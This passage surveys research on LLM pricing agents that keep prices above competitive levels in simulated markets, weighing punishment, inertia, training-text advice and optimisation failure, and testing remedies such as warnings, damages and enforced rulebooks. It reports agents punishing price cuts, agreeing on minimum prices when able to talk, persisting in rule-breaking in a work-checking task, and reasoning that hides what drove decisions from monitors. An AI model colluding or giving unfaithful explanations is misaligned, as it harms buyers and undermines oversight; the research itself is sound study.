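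Lee also reports how often a firm "matched" an undercut, meaning that it ended the next round within two cents of the rival, and concludes that GPT usually matched late undercuts. This measure is misleading because it can count a firm as matching when it hasn't lowered its price. GPT matched 68 percent of late undercuts but lowered its price after only 30 percent, so in many cases it must have left its price unchanged after a one-cent cut, or the rival must have raised its price again.

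A response rate of one in five can deter undercutting if the punishment is severe enough. In the four-firm market, if every cut carried a 20 percent chance of a permanent return to the Nash price, a firm with a discount factor above about 0.87 would hold the joint-monopoly price. But the responses Lee measured fell far short of a permanent price war, and a firm that undercut settled Gemini or Claude rivals by a few cents would usually have gained from it.

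This evidence weighs against punishment as the reason prices stayed high in the settled markets. Prices seem to have stayed high mainly because the agents had stopped trying anything else. The agents may still have expected retaliation, since rivals had answered about half of the early undercuts with price cuts, and tacit collusion requires only that firms expect punishment. But by the later rounds that expectation would have been largely wrong. The threat of punishment is even less able to explain the runs where prices stayed at 3.00, because a price war that ended at the Nash price would have more than doubled every firm's profit.

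These response rates cover only the next round, so they miss delayed reactions. They also combine all the markets in which a model appeared, including those where GPT's drift produced frequent but meaningless undercuts. Most importantly, Lee never forced a firm to make a large cut, and an agent that ignores a difference of a few cents might react strongly to a difference of forty. GPT-4 was more responsive in the two-firm markets of Fish and colleagues, where firms on average lowered their prices after a rival's cut and the effect faded over several rounds.

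## Are the high prices a strategy or a failure to find the equilibrium?

The cause of the high prices appears to differ between models. GPT-5.2 responds to a price cut much as a colluding firm would, but most other models given the same test do not. The evidence for GPT-4, whose prices started the debate, is indirect.

There are four main explanations for the high prices. Agents may avoid undercutting their rivals because they expect to be punished for it, which would be tacit collusion. They may repeat business advice from their training text, such as "avoid price wars", whether or not it suits the market. They may stop experimenting early and stay near the price they had reached. Or they may be unable to find the most profitable price while a rival's price keeps changing. Under each explanation, agents would respond differently when a researcher intervenes in the market.

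| Explanation | After a forced price cut | After a new rival takes over | Alone in the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | The other firm cuts by more than its short-run interest requires, and the forced cut loses money | High prices last only if the newcomer expects punishment or learns to | Finds the best price |
| Business advice | The reply follows the advice, such as matching the rival, whatever it earns | A newcomer running the same model behaves like the old rival | Uses a familiar markup, which shifts with the wording of the prompt |
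| Inertia | Little reply, so the cut pays | The remaining firm keeps its price | Stays near its early prices |
| Inability to optimise | No consistent reply | The same errors continue | Misses the best price |

The explanations can overlap. Advice to avoid price wars may come from training text and still be sound in a given market. An agent that prices well without competitors may fail against a rival, because its past profits then depend partly on the rival's prices.

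### What GPT-4 wrote about price wars

Fish and colleagues looked for the threat of punishment in their agents' notes. They split the plans from the 42 main duopoly markets into 88,419 sentences and searched for "price war" or "pricing war". Only 239 contained either phrase. About 60 percent of these came from agents with P1, the prompt that led to higher prices, although P1 agents wrote slightly less than half of all the sentences.

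A plan that mentions a price war might propose starting one, so the researchers sorted the 239 sentences by meaning. An OpenAI program turned each sentence into a list of 3,072 numbers, with similar lists for sentences with similar meanings. The researchers compared each list with the average for four sentences about avoiding a price war and the average for four about starting one. By this measure, 221 of the 239 sentences were about avoiding a price war. The method also sorted 14 test sentences correctly, but eight of those were the sentences used to compute the averages.

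Fewer than one in 100 of the markets' roughly 25,200 plans mentioned a price war. An agent could still act on a worry about price wars without writing it down, and a mention does not show that the worry affected the price.

Fish and colleagues tested whether an agent's plans affect the price it sets, using a method they call implantation. They rewound a market to just before one of rounds 2 to 13, replaced one agent's plans with a single sentence, erased its insights, and let it set a price. They then compared this price with the one the agent had originally set in that round. Three sentences about avoiding price wars gave 3,024 comparisons, and four about undercutting gave 4,032.

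| Implanted plan | Change in price, all agents | P1 agents | P2 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +0.039 | +0.020 | +0.058 |
| Undercut the rival | −0.038 | −0.050 | −0.025 |

Fish and colleagues describe each overall change as approximately 5 percent of the joint-monopoly markup. That markup is 0.925, so each change is just over 4 percent of it. For comparison, P2 firms ended the main experiment 0.22 above the Nash price. The changes are small, but they measure the effect in a single round, and a plan that an agent kept copying forward could have a larger effect.

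The individual figures are hard to interpret because they compare agents whose insights were erased with original agents that still had all their notes. The difference between the two experiments, 0.077, is more reliable because both removed the same notes. But if losing the notes alone raised prices by 0.03, the price-war sentences would have raised them by only 0.009 more, and the undercutting sentences would have lowered them by 0.068. A comparison group with a neutral plan and no insights would show how much each kind of sentence contributed.

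All three price-war sentences also include pricing advice, two against drastic price drops and one against constant undercutting. An agent that charges more after reading a plan with one of these sentences may be following the advice rather than trying to avoid retaliation. To isolate the effect of concern about retaliation, the researchers would have to implant the same advice with and without the mention of a price war.

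Fish and colleagues take the smaller price rise among P1 agents as a sign that these agents were already inclined to avoid price wars. A simpler possibility is that P1 agents were already charging more in the early rounds. They would then have had less room to raise their prices and more room to cut them, which would produce the same pattern.

Implantation shows that GPT-4's written plans affect its prices. It is much weaker evidence that worries about retaliation kept prices high in the original markets, where the agents rarely wrote about retaliation.

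The researchers also grouped all 88,419 sentences into 20 clusters by meaning and had GPT-4o summarise each cluster in four words. The cluster most typical of P2 was "Continue undercutting competitor's price", and the one most typical of P1 was about keeping prices within a profitable range. P2 agents planned more exploration, while P1 agents wrote more about sustaining prices and reacting to the competitor.

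Staying in a range that has been profitable is at least as consistent with inertia as with punishment. Another cluster was about reducing production costs, which the agents could not do. That looks like general business advice rather than analysis of their market.

### What past prices can reveal

Fish and colleagues also tested whether firms followed each other's prices. Using rounds 101 to 300, they estimated the equation

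pᵢ,ₜ = αᵢ + γpᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + δpⱼ,ₜ₋₁ + error,

where pᵢ,ₜ is a firm's price in round t, pⱼ,ₜ₋₁ is its rival's price in the previous round, and αᵢ is a separate baseline for each firm in each run. The coefficient γ measures how much a firm's own price persists, and δ measures how much it responds to its rival.

| | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence of own price (γ) | 0.484 | 0.280 |
| Response to rival's price (δ) | 0.103 | 0.022 |
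| Share of price variation explained | 21% | 8% |

All four coefficients are positive, although the response to the rival under P2 is only marginally significant (p < 0.10). Fish and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with a reward-punishment scheme that is steeper and longer-lasting under P1.

The measured response is too weak to deter a price cut. If one P1 firm lowers its price by 0.10 for one round, the equation predicts that the other will charge about 0.010 less in the next round, 0.005 less in the one after, and so on. If the cut is from the joint-monopoly price, the firm that made it would gain 4.3 in profit and lose only about 1.0 over all the later rounds.

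This response is also weaker than that of a firm with no interest in punishment. Because prices are strategic complements, such a firm also cuts its price when its rival does. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, by Tran and Yu, puts that firm's best response at 0.36 to 0.44 per unit of the rival's cut for prices between the Nash and joint-monopoly levels. A P1 firm's response would build up to only 0.20 even if the rival's cut were permanent. A coefficient above zero is therefore not enough to show punishment, because the response must exceed the best response.

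The low share of explained variation is another reason for caution. Demand had no random shocks, so the remaining variation must come from other things the agents did, such as experimenting, following their notes or reacting to earlier rounds. A single average response could also hide rare but severe punishment of large cuts, so these results do not rule it out.

Prices from undisturbed play cannot establish a punishment strategy. Two firms that gradually lower their prices for separate reasons will appear to follow each other. And if the threat of punishment works perfectly, nobody undercuts, so there is no punishment to measure. Tran and Yu found a clear false positive when they gave gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, the set-up of Fish and colleagues but told it that only the current round counted, which removed any reason to punish a rival. Its coefficient on the rival's last price was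 still 0.21, twice that of GPT-4 under P1.

### Forcing a price cut

Tran and Yu tested for punishment directly. They copied a running market, including each agent's history and notes, and forced one firm in the copy to cut its price by 10 percent for one round. Both versions used the same random seeds, so any later difference should come from the cut, apart from some noise in OpenAI's service. A rival that matches the full cut in the next round, for example by following the other firm from 1.81 to 1.63, has a response of 1.

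To check that the test could detect punishment, the researchers first told Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer any price cut with a round at the Nash price. The model lowered its price by 1.72 for each unit of a forced cut, and the cut lost money.

Of nine models that received no such instruction, only GPT-5.2 punished. With the P1 prompt and high reasoning effort, its response was 1.01, compared with 0.37 for a firm that maximises current profit. The response disappeared under a prompt stating that only the current round counted.

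Matching a cut for one round can be enough to deter it. At the joint-monopoly price, a firm that cuts its price by 10 percent for one round gains 6.8 in profit. If its rival matches the cut in the next round, after the first firm has returned to the high price, the first firm loses 10.0. However, GPT-5.2's profits were too noisy to confirm that its response made undercutting unprofitable.

Matching price cuts did not reliably lead to high profits for GPT-5.2 either. Only two of its eight markets reached cartel-like prices, while two settled at low prices and two were still falling when the runs ended after 100 rounds. Average profit was 1.14 times the Nash profit, which is not a significant difference. The response to cuts is good evidence of punishment, but it does not by itself explain why prices are high in one market and low in another.

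The open models seem to have relied more on the numbers in the prompt. Tran and Yu multiplied the cost and all demand values measured in money by ten, which should make every equilibrium price, competitive or collusive, ten times as high. But Qwen3-8B went from charging about 2.3 times its cost to about 1.9 times. The change of units shifted the price index in six of seven tests of open models, which suggests that they were using rules of thumb rather than an equilibrium strategy.

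They also showed that two markets can have the same prices for different reasons. They trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, by trial and error against two simple programs separately. One program copied the model's last price, so it matched any price cut in the next round. The other often undercut the monopoly price. They then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. Both pairs charged twice their cost in nearly every round and earned about 1.5 times the Nash profit.

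The two kinds of training led to different responses when one firm was forced to cut its price by 10 percent. Agents trained against the copying program ignored the cut, and the firm that made it gained 39 percent of one round's Nash profit. These agents had learned to avoid punishment but not to punish. In the main example of the other training, the agents matched the cut in full, and the firm that made it lost 18 percent of one round's Nash profit. However, this punishment sustained high prices in only four of nine training runs, and cuts of up to 5 percent were still profitable.

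### Replacing a rival

Replacing one firm should show whether high prices depend on the relationship between two agents, as they did for Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's Q-learners, or on each agent's own habits. For language models, the closest evidence comes from a task without prices. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had pairs of agents check each other's work under a rule they could follow only by rejecting that work. Once both agents had begun to ignore the rule, Cahyono replaced one of them with a new agent that had no memory of the earlier rounds.

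After the reward for accepting work had stopped, the remaining agent usually kept breaking the rule, while the newcomer followed it. Erasing both agents' memories ended the behaviour, so the habit depended on the individual agent and its record, not on its old partner. If pricing agents behave similarly, a firm could keep its price high after its rival is replaced, even though any original understanding between the two no longer exists.

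Cahyono also tried a pricing game, but it did not give a usable test. In the checking task, a new agent starts by following the rule, so a return to the rule is easy to recognise. A new pricing agent has no competitive starting point, so if prices remain high after a replacement, the old firm's behaviour may have persisted or the newcomer may have started high.

### Whether the written reasoning can be trusted

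Agents often mention price wars that they would not start. In Tran and Yu's pricing experiments, GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 percent of its responses, and the open models did so in up to 16 percent. Only GPT-5.2 retaliated when a rival undercut it. A keyword search for threats would therefore have flagged several models that did not retaliate.

Written reasoning can also leave out what influenced a decision. Lee and Park cite tests in which reasoning models that used a planted hint mentioned it less than 20 percent of the time. In their own study, they had another language model list the causes and effects that each pricing agent described, then used statistical tests to check for the same links in the price records. They separately compared the agents' stated intentions, such as competing or cooperating, with their actions.

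Across nine models, accurate reasoning did not coincide with competitive pricing. The most collusive model openly stated its cooperative intentions but explained poorly what drove its prices. When three firms competed, GPT-5 gave the most accurate explanation of any model, but it still charged more than the Nash price.

An agent can truthfully write that it watches its rival's price and wants to protect its margin, but a seller acting legally could write the same. A monitor that checks whether the explanation is honest would find nothing wrong, even though buyers are paying more. The price records that Lee and Park use as ground truth also come from undisturbed play, so they can show that one price tends to follow another but not what an agent would do after a large price cut.

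Written reasoning can still suggest what to test. Implantation makes better use of it than reading alone, because researchers change the text and measure what happens to the price.

### How a shared model can keep prices high

High prices can also last without punishment if the sellers share a model that learns from their combined results. Cao and Hu (2026) analyse this case mathematically in *LLM Collusion*, which they retitled *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture* in a June 2026 revision.

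Two sellers take recommendations from the same language model, and each charges either a high price or a low one. Their profits depend on a number r between 1 and 2, which measures how profitable high prices are:

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges high | 2r | r |
| Seller charges low | 2 + r | 2 |

If r is 1.5, each seller earns 3 when both charge the high price and 2 when both charge the low one. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 3.5 and the other earns 1.5. Each seller therefore earns more by charging the low price, whatever its rival does, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

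In each round, the shared model favours the high price with probability θ, its propensity. Each seller then receives a recommendation that matches the favoured price with probability ρ, the output fidelity. This fidelity is lower when the model's replies vary randomly or a seller sometimes ignores the advice. From time to time, the provider retrains the model on the sellers' results. Retraining raises θ if sellers earned more after high recommendations than after low ones, and lowers it otherwise.

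The key quantity is how often both sellers receive the same recommendation:

m = ρ² + (1 − ρ)².

When θ is one half, which is the most favourable case for high prices, a high recommendation earns r(1 + m) on average and a low one earns 2 + r(1 − m). The high recommendation does better if m is greater than 1/r. With r at 1.5, the sellers must receive the same advice more than two-thirds of the time. In terms of fidelity, the threshold is

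ρ = [1 + √((2 − r)/r)] / 2,

or about 0.789.

Below the threshold, retraining moves the model towards low prices from any starting point. Above it, there are two stable outcomes, and the model's initial propensity, θ, determines which one it reaches. At a fidelity of 0.85, a model that starts with θ below 0.154 ends up recommending low prices, while one that starts above 0.154 settles at a θ of 0.846, and each seller then charges the high price in about 74 percent of rounds. With perfect fidelity, any starting θ between 0 and 1 leads to high prices in every round.

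These results assume that the provider retrains on large amounts of data. With less data, chance can lead the model to either high or low prices. Cao and Hu ran 20 simulations for each batch size at a fidelity of 0.85, starting with θ at one half. The model settled on high prices in 15 percent of the simulations when the provider retrained it after every round, and in all of them when the provider retrained it every 64 rounds.

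The high price persists because the retraining rule fails to separate the effect of a seller's own price from the effect of its rival's. When a seller receives a high recommendation, its rival probably received one too, and the rival's high price makes the round profitable. Either seller could still earn more by ignoring the advice and charging the low price, so this is a failure to optimise, although it leaves both sellers better off. Neither seller threatens to punish a price cut, and if one were forced to cut its price, the other would not respond in the next round.

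The theory cannot directly explain the experiments of Fish and colleagues, because their agents' queries did not enter the model's training data and the model did not change during the runs. It also gives no estimate of ρ for any real model. But some experiments show the shared preferences that the theory assumes. In Lee's markets, for example, all the Gemini firms opened at the same price, and so did all the Claude firms.

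### Weighing the explanations

Inability to optimise best explains the prices set by the weakest models. The small DeepSeek model in the position paper on certification priced badly even without a rival, and several open models changed their relative markup when the currency changed. Keystone's results suggest a milder version of the problem in GPT-4o, which took 300 to 500 rounds to find the best price without a rival, while o3-mini needed 50.

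This explanation is less convincing for GPT-4, which priced well as a lone seller and found the Nash quantity against two predictable opponents. It also doesn't fit Keppo and colleagues' larger DeepSeek model, whose myopic agents found the Nash price.

Inertia accounts well for Lee's settled markets, where Gemini and Claude rarely retaliated and some Gemini prices never moved. It could also help explain the high own-price persistence under P1. It does not explain prices that keep moving, as in the o3-mini runs. Even a changing price need not involve strategy, since a search rule that ignores the rival reproduced most of the fall in prices among Bichler and colleagues' distribution agents.

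The evidence that models learned to price high from business advice comes mostly from the effects of wording. Cao and Hu cite an experiment in which language models cooperated about 98 percent of the time when a game was presented as a real business situation, but only 37 percent when the same rules were set in an imaginary world. Ordinary business writing may well favour high prices. Fish and colleagues cite research in which more skilled human managers preferred to maintain prices, while less skilled ones overestimated the gains from undercutting. But researchers cannot yet trace a model's price to particular training documents. The small DeepSeek model also charged more when letters replaced the business terms in its prompt, so business language cannot explain every high price.

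The best evidence of punishment is GPT-5.2's response to forced price cuts. Gemini 3.1 Pro also punished a forced expansion in Yao, Chen and Zhang's Cournot game, although it may have been advised to. The difference between Keppo and colleagues' patient and myopic agents also fits the theory, but it may only show that the model follows instructions. For GPT-4, the notes and the regression have no support from a forced price cut, so it remains unclear whether the model punishes.

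The most useful next experiment would combine these tests in one market with GPT-5.2, which has already set high prices and responded to price cuts. Researchers would start the firms at random prices, let the market settle, and copy it many times. In some copies, they would force one firm to cut or raise its price by various amounts and measure whether the rival's response makes each cut unprofitable. In others, they would replace the rival with a newcomer or a program that always plays its best response, or change the wording of the prompt but keep the price record the same.

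To test what the agent expects, researchers would alter the record in another set of copies to show several earlier price cuts that had gone unanswered and earned more. An agent that had held back only because it expected punishment should then start to undercut, while one that was following a habit or general advice should change little. Final prices that depended mainly on the random starting prices would suggest inertia. If the agent also failed to find the best price against a rival whose price never changed, the problem would be its ability to optimise.

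## What brings prices back toward the competitive level?

Researchers have lowered prices in these markets by changing the agents' instructions, the profit they receive, the competition they face or the model. Changing profits and competition has worked more consistently than changing instructions, though most of the tests are small. Some changes pushed prices well below the Nash level, so firms gave up profit they could have earned without colluding.

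In September 2026, Garra tested three such changes on DeepSeek-V3.1, because GPT-4 was too expensive. Garra first reran the P1 and P2 markets of Fish and colleagues, with 21 markets for each prompt. Of the P1 markets, 76 percent ended above the Nash price, but only one ended above the joint-monopoly price. Prices in the P2 markets averaged slightly below the Nash price, so the gap between the two prompts reappeared.

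Garra then tried each change in seven markets per prompt, with the cost fixed at 1. The prices are averages over rounds 251 to 300.

| Change | P1 price | P2 price | Nash price | P1 price index | P2 price index | P1 markets above Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 1.398 | 1.473 | 0.57 | −0.17 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.582 | 1.453 | 1.473 | 0.24 | −0.04 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages deducted from profit | 1.508 | 1.432 | 1.473 | 0.08 | −0.09 | 3 of 7 |
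| Additional seller | 1.325 | 1.290 | 1.389 | −0.37 | −0.57 | 0 of 7 |

Garra tested whether P1 and P2 still differed after each change, but not whether the change itself lowered prices. The baseline may also be high by chance, since all seven P1 markets with a cost of 1 ended above the Nash price, compared with 9 of the 14 at the other two price scales. The order of the results is more reliable than the size of each effect.

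### Changing the instruction

Garra warned the agents that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and that sustained supracompetitive pricing "may trigger intervention or penalties". The warning was the only change, and no penalty followed. The P1 price fell about halfway to the Nash level.

Keppo and colleagues found a much larger effect from a simple instruction to avoid collusion. In five runs with two patient GPT-5-mini agents, the average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above the cost of 1. At that price each firm earns about 2.2 a round, a tenth of its Nash profit. When only one agent could see its rival's prices, the same instruction lowered the average from 2.09 to 1.44, close to the Nash price.

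Responses also varied in the position paper on certification, where the instruction brought GPT-5.4 to the Nash price but made a small DeepSeek model charge more. The results probably vary partly because the agents do not know the demand formula. An agent trying to avoid supracompetitive prices may be unable to tell whether 1.58 is one. Pricing just above cost is a safe way to obey, but it sacrifices profit. Keppo and colleagues acknowledge that firms may have no incentive to add such an instruction, and that an authority may be unable to verify it.

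### Changing what the agents earn

Garra's second change took money away from firms that overcharged. It follows a 2005 model by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which damages that grow with the overcharge reduce the price a cartel eventually settles on, but a fixed fine does not affect that price.

Each round, the program deducts an expected penalty of φ × X from a firm's profit instead of drawing fines at random. Here φ is the probability that a regulator detects the overcharging. From round 25 it is at least 0.02, and it rises when the average price index over the past 25 rounds exceeds 0.2 or when prices jump. X is a running total of the firm's overcharges. Each round, the program keeps 90 percent of the old total and adds 15 percent of the latest overcharge, which is the firm's price minus the Nash price, multiplied by its sales.

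If both firms steadily charged the joint-monopoly price, φ would be 0.66 and the penalty would take about 16 of each firm's 33.75 profit, leaving less than the 22.3 it could earn at the Nash price. But the penalty is small at moderate prices. At a common price of 1.65, it is only about 2, which leaves each firm with nearly 27. Two firms that coordinated perfectly would therefore still charge about 1.65. The agents ended at 1.51, so they could have colluded further and earned more despite the penalty.

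The agents did not know the formula, and Garra found no clear sign in their plans that they had noticed a regulator. One agent recorded that charging 1.70 against a rival's 1.69 had earned 26.16, its lowest recent profit, and attributed this to the rival undercutting it. Without the penalty, it would have earned about 29.9. Being undercut by one cent reduces profit by only about 0.5, so most of the loss came from the hidden penalty. The penalty could discourage high prices without the agent understanding why they had become less profitable.

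A real regulator could not easily copy this scheme, because the program calculates the penalty from the exact Nash and joint-monopoly prices.

### A written ban and an enforced one

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used Lin and colleagues' two-product quantity game to compare words with enforcement more directly. They paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three same-model pairs and three cross-provider pairs. Each pair played 15 runs under each of three conditions, for a total of 90 runs per condition.

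The first condition had no rules against collusion. In the second, the prompt prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market by product and restricting output to raise prices. It also warned that the agents' decisions might be monitored, but nothing happened to a firm that broke the rules.

The third condition used a public rulebook that ordinary programs enforced. One program checked each round for signs of collusion, such as highly concentrated sales, firms specialising in different products, or both firms changing output in the same direction at once. A second program then moved the offending firm through a fixed series of sanctions:

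1. A warning cost nothing.
2. Fines took 35, 75 or 100 percent of the round's profit, with a minimum of 200.
3. Suspension stopped the firm's production for several rounds.

After two rounds of improved market structure, a firm earned a credit it could spend to lower its fine by one level. Every round, each agent received a notice with its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to return to good standing.

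The fines were large compared with the gains from dividing the market. In Lin and colleagues' main example, full division earns each firm 1,800 a round, 356 more than the Nash equilibrium, and the lowest fine would be 630. Division would earn less than the Nash equilibrium if the program fined a firm in more than about 56 percent of rounds at the lowest rate, or 26 percent at the middle rate.

The main outcome is a score from 0 to 4, based on how much firms specialise and how concentrated sales are compared with the Nash equilibrium.

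| Firms | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
| All runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The share of runs with the highest score fell from 50 percent to 44 percent with the written ban and to 6 percent with enforcement. The ban seems to have helped with Grok-4 Fast and backfired with GPT-5 Mini, perhaps because it described market division to agents that might not have thought of it. Without rules, cross-provider pairs averaged 3.22 and same-model pairs 2.98. With enforcement, both averaged about 1.8, so the rules worked as well on cross-provider pairs as on same-model pairs.

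The programs issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, with at least one sanction in 81 of the 90 runs. The agents were therefore mostly reacting to sanctions, and the threat alone was rarely enough to make them comply.

The experiment does not show that buyers paid less. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report no prices, and although total profit was 16 percent lower with enforcement than without rules, fines account for part of that drop. The score also measures two of the things that the program punishes. If each firm made 30 units of each product, the price would be 70, the same as under full market division, and each firm would earn 1,500, more than at the Nash equilibrium. The score would still be 0, because neither firm specialises and sales are evenly split. The program also checks for outputs that stay too similar, so it might flag these firms, but the published scores would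 not show the high price.

Firms also received more information under enforcement than under the ban. The notices gave them updates every round and advised them to "diversify across commodities". A condition with the notices but no fines would show how much of the improvement came from the fines.

### Why payoffs may succeed where words fail

A ban on collusion doesn't change the profit goal in an agent's prompt or its record of which choices earned the most. To obey, the agent has to set aside that record and decide for itself which choices count as collusion. A penalty lowers the profits recorded for high prices, so even an agent that only pursues profit has a reason to move away from them.

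A fine works only if the agent responds to the lower payoff. In Cahyono's work-checking task, where agents had fallen into the habit of breaking a rule, an unexplained penalty of 10 points per violation had no significant effect on any of three models. When a message named the violation, joint rule-breaking by GPT-6-Luna agents fell from 83 to 19 percent of rounds, but the other two models still broke the rule in more than 80 percent. Pricing agents may learn from penalties more easily because they can try many prices and compare the profits. Still, we can't assume that every fine will work, though explaining the reason for it may help with some models.

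Another approach is to review an agent's decisions during play. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, a workshop paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Anto and Vazquez reported that the effect of this review varied by model.

### Changing the competition

Garra's third change added a seller that set a random price between 1.43 and 1.52 each round, without learning or responding to the others. It lowered the Nash price by 0.08, but the P1 agents cut their price by about 0.40. Ordinary competition from a third product therefore explains only about a fifth of the drop.

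The new seller also reduced the gain from collusion. With a third seller that always charges about 1.47, perfect collusion raises the two agents' profits by about 12 percent, compared with 51 percent in the duopoly.

Adding a third firm does not always lower prices. In Keppo and colleagues' markets, a third patient agent of the same kind raised the price from 1.80 to 2.00. Garra's seller could not match its rivals' price increases, which may matter more than the number of firms, although the two experiments used different models. Similarly, in Deshpande and Jacobson's quantity markets, prices fell to about the Nash level when a best-response program ran the two largest firms. Neither change is light regulation, since an authority would have to bring in a real seller or take over the decisions of existing ones.

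Garra also reports that all three changes made the agents write fewer sentences about price wars. The count was 1,610 in the baseline, 503 with the warning, 670 with the damages and 160 with the extra seller. But the baseline count appears to come from all 42 original markets, whereas the count for each change comes from only 14. If so, the counts per market are about 38, 36, 48 and 11, and only the extra seller reduced the count much.

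Platforms could instead change what the agents see. Bichler and colleagues suggest delayed or summarised market feedback in place of raw price histories, but they warn that feedback design is not a simple policy tool.

### Changing the model

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, retrained GPT-4o on a different game, a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. Each version learned from 400 worked examples. The "rational" version learned to maximise its own payoff, while the "moral" version learned to weigh that payoff equally with the one it would get if the other player followed the same strategy.

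Lu and colleagues then put the agents into the logit duopoly with P1 and P2. They ran three markets of 300 rounds for each pairing and prompt, and averaged prices over the last 20 rounds.

| Both firms | P1 price | P2 price |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 1.838 | 1.528 |
| Rational version | 1.726 | 1.475 |
| Moral version | 1.639 | 1.436 |

Both kinds of training lowered prices and narrowed the price gap between the prompts. The moral agents charged the least, and with P2 their prices were slightly below the Nash price. When a moral agent faced a rational one, both charged between 1.65 and 1.69 with P1 and about 1.49 with P2.

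The moral agents' low prices are surprising, because their trained preference should make them charge more. Two sellers that each ask "what would I earn if my rival did the same?" are partly maximising joint profit. With equal weights, their equilibrium price satisfies

p − c = μ / (1 − 1.5q),

where q is each firm's share of buyers, as before. The solution is about 1.71, well above the Nash price of 1.473. In the training game, the moral version did cooperate more with the other player, but cooperation between sellers means high prices.

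Lu and colleagues see the low prices under P2 as consistent with a morality that favours rules everyone could follow. That would make sense if the agent also considered buyers, but the training formula does not include them. The training may have changed the model more broadly, for example by making it reluctant to adjust its price. Training GPT-4o on 400 unrelated examples would help test this. With three markets per condition and no significance tests, the differences between versions could also be partly due to chance.

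Training in the pricing game itself can lower prices too, but the result depends on the training partner. Before training, the very small model in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* charged so much that it earned 13 percent of the Nash profit. Reinforcement learning against copies of itself brought its price down to about the Nash level within 50 rounds of training. When the training partner copied the model's last price, the model learned to charge the joint-monopoly price.

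Even the competitive result did not hold when the scale of prices changed. The model had learned to add half a unit to its cost, which is close to the Nash markup of 0.47 in its training market. When the researchers multiplied the cost and the other money values by ten, the model still added only half a unit, although the Nash markup was now 4.73. A regulator that tested the model only in its training market would have wrongly concluded that it had learned to compete.

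### Are the lower prices stable and profitable?

A market can have low average prices without having settled. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the rational agents with P2 averaged almost exactly the Nash price, but their individual prices were widely scattered around it. In most of Keppo and colleagues' markets, prices also took longer to converge when the agents were instructed to avoid collusion. When one agent was patient and the other myopic, convergence took an average of 555 rounds with the instruction and 194 without it. These times varied greatly between runs, and with only five runs per condition, the averages are rough.

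Garra's markets with an additional seller were steadier. Over rounds 101 to 300, a P1 agent's price closely followed its own previous price (coefficient 0.98) and barely responded to the other agent's (0.02, compared with 0.17 without the additional seller). Prices stayed below the Nash level in the later rounds, with no sign of a continuing price war. Each agent still earned about 12 a round with P1, roughly a tenth less than at the new Nash price.

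None of these experiments systematically checks for sales below cost. Garra and Lu and colleagues compare prices with both the Nash and the joint-monopoly levels, so they would notice prices so high that they reduced the firms' own profits. Keppo and colleagues also use both benchmarks in their main experiments, but their summary of the GPT-5-mini results gives only the distance from the Nash price. The GPT-5-mini agents came closest to selling at a loss. When told to avoid collusion, two myopic agents set an average price of 1.033, with a standard deviation of 0.023 between runs, so some individual prices may have been below the cost of 1.

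## How much do these simulations say about real markets?

The experiments so far are good evidence of how particular agents behave in simple markets, but much weaker evidence of what would happen to air fares or shop prices, because they share assumptions that don't hold in real markets. Researchers have relaxed some of these assumptions, but rarely more than one at a time.

| Assumption | Tests with language models that relax it | Effect on prices |
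|---|---|---|
| Steady demand | Fish and colleagues and the position paper on certification added small random shocks | Little change, still above the Nash level |
| Steady costs | Only games where firms pay to lower their own costs | Unknown, with no fixed-cost version for comparison |
| Few firms | Markets of three to six firms | Mixed at three firms and usually lower beyond that, but mostly above the Nash level |
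| No entry | Garra's extra seller, which priced at random; no test where high prices attract a new firm | Lower with the extra seller, otherwise unknown |
| Visible rival prices | Keppo and colleagues hid them from one firm, Bichler and colleagues from one or both | Lower in the logit market, still far above cost in a mixed market with identical products |
| No human override | None | Unknown |
| No communication | Several experiments in 2026 | Some models agree on minimum prices, others refuse |

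The experiments' most important omission is probably the entry of new firms. Suppose two firms in the logit market charge the joint-monopoly price of 1.925 and a third firm arrives with a similar product. It could charge about 1.59 and earn 34 in its first round, while each incumbent's profit fell from 34 to 14. If the incumbents had been charging the Nash price, the newcomer could have earned only about 15. High prices therefore more than double the reward for entering, which would attract new firms. The omission matters less where entry is slow or expensive.

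A manager who approves each price could make prices higher or lower. Some of Lee's Gemini firms kept prices so high that hardly anyone bought, and a manager would probably have noticed the low sales and cut the price. But a manager who dislikes price wars might have blocked the cuts that brought o3-mini's prices down to the Nash level.

### When the agents can talk

Results from markets where agents can exchange messages are not further evidence of tacit collusion, because those agents may simply agree on a high price rather than reach it through their prices alone, as agents that cannot communicate must.

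Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes Bertrand games with three to eight agents, which all had the same wholesale cost and each aimed to maximise their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began coordinating almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on explicit minimum prices.

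When Anthropic removed every direct channel between the agents, they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but equal prices alone don't establish it, because competing sellers of identical goods would also charge the same price, though one close to cost. Anthropic gives neither the price the agents settled on nor the number of runs, so it is unclear how much more buyers paid than they would have under competition, if they paid more at all.

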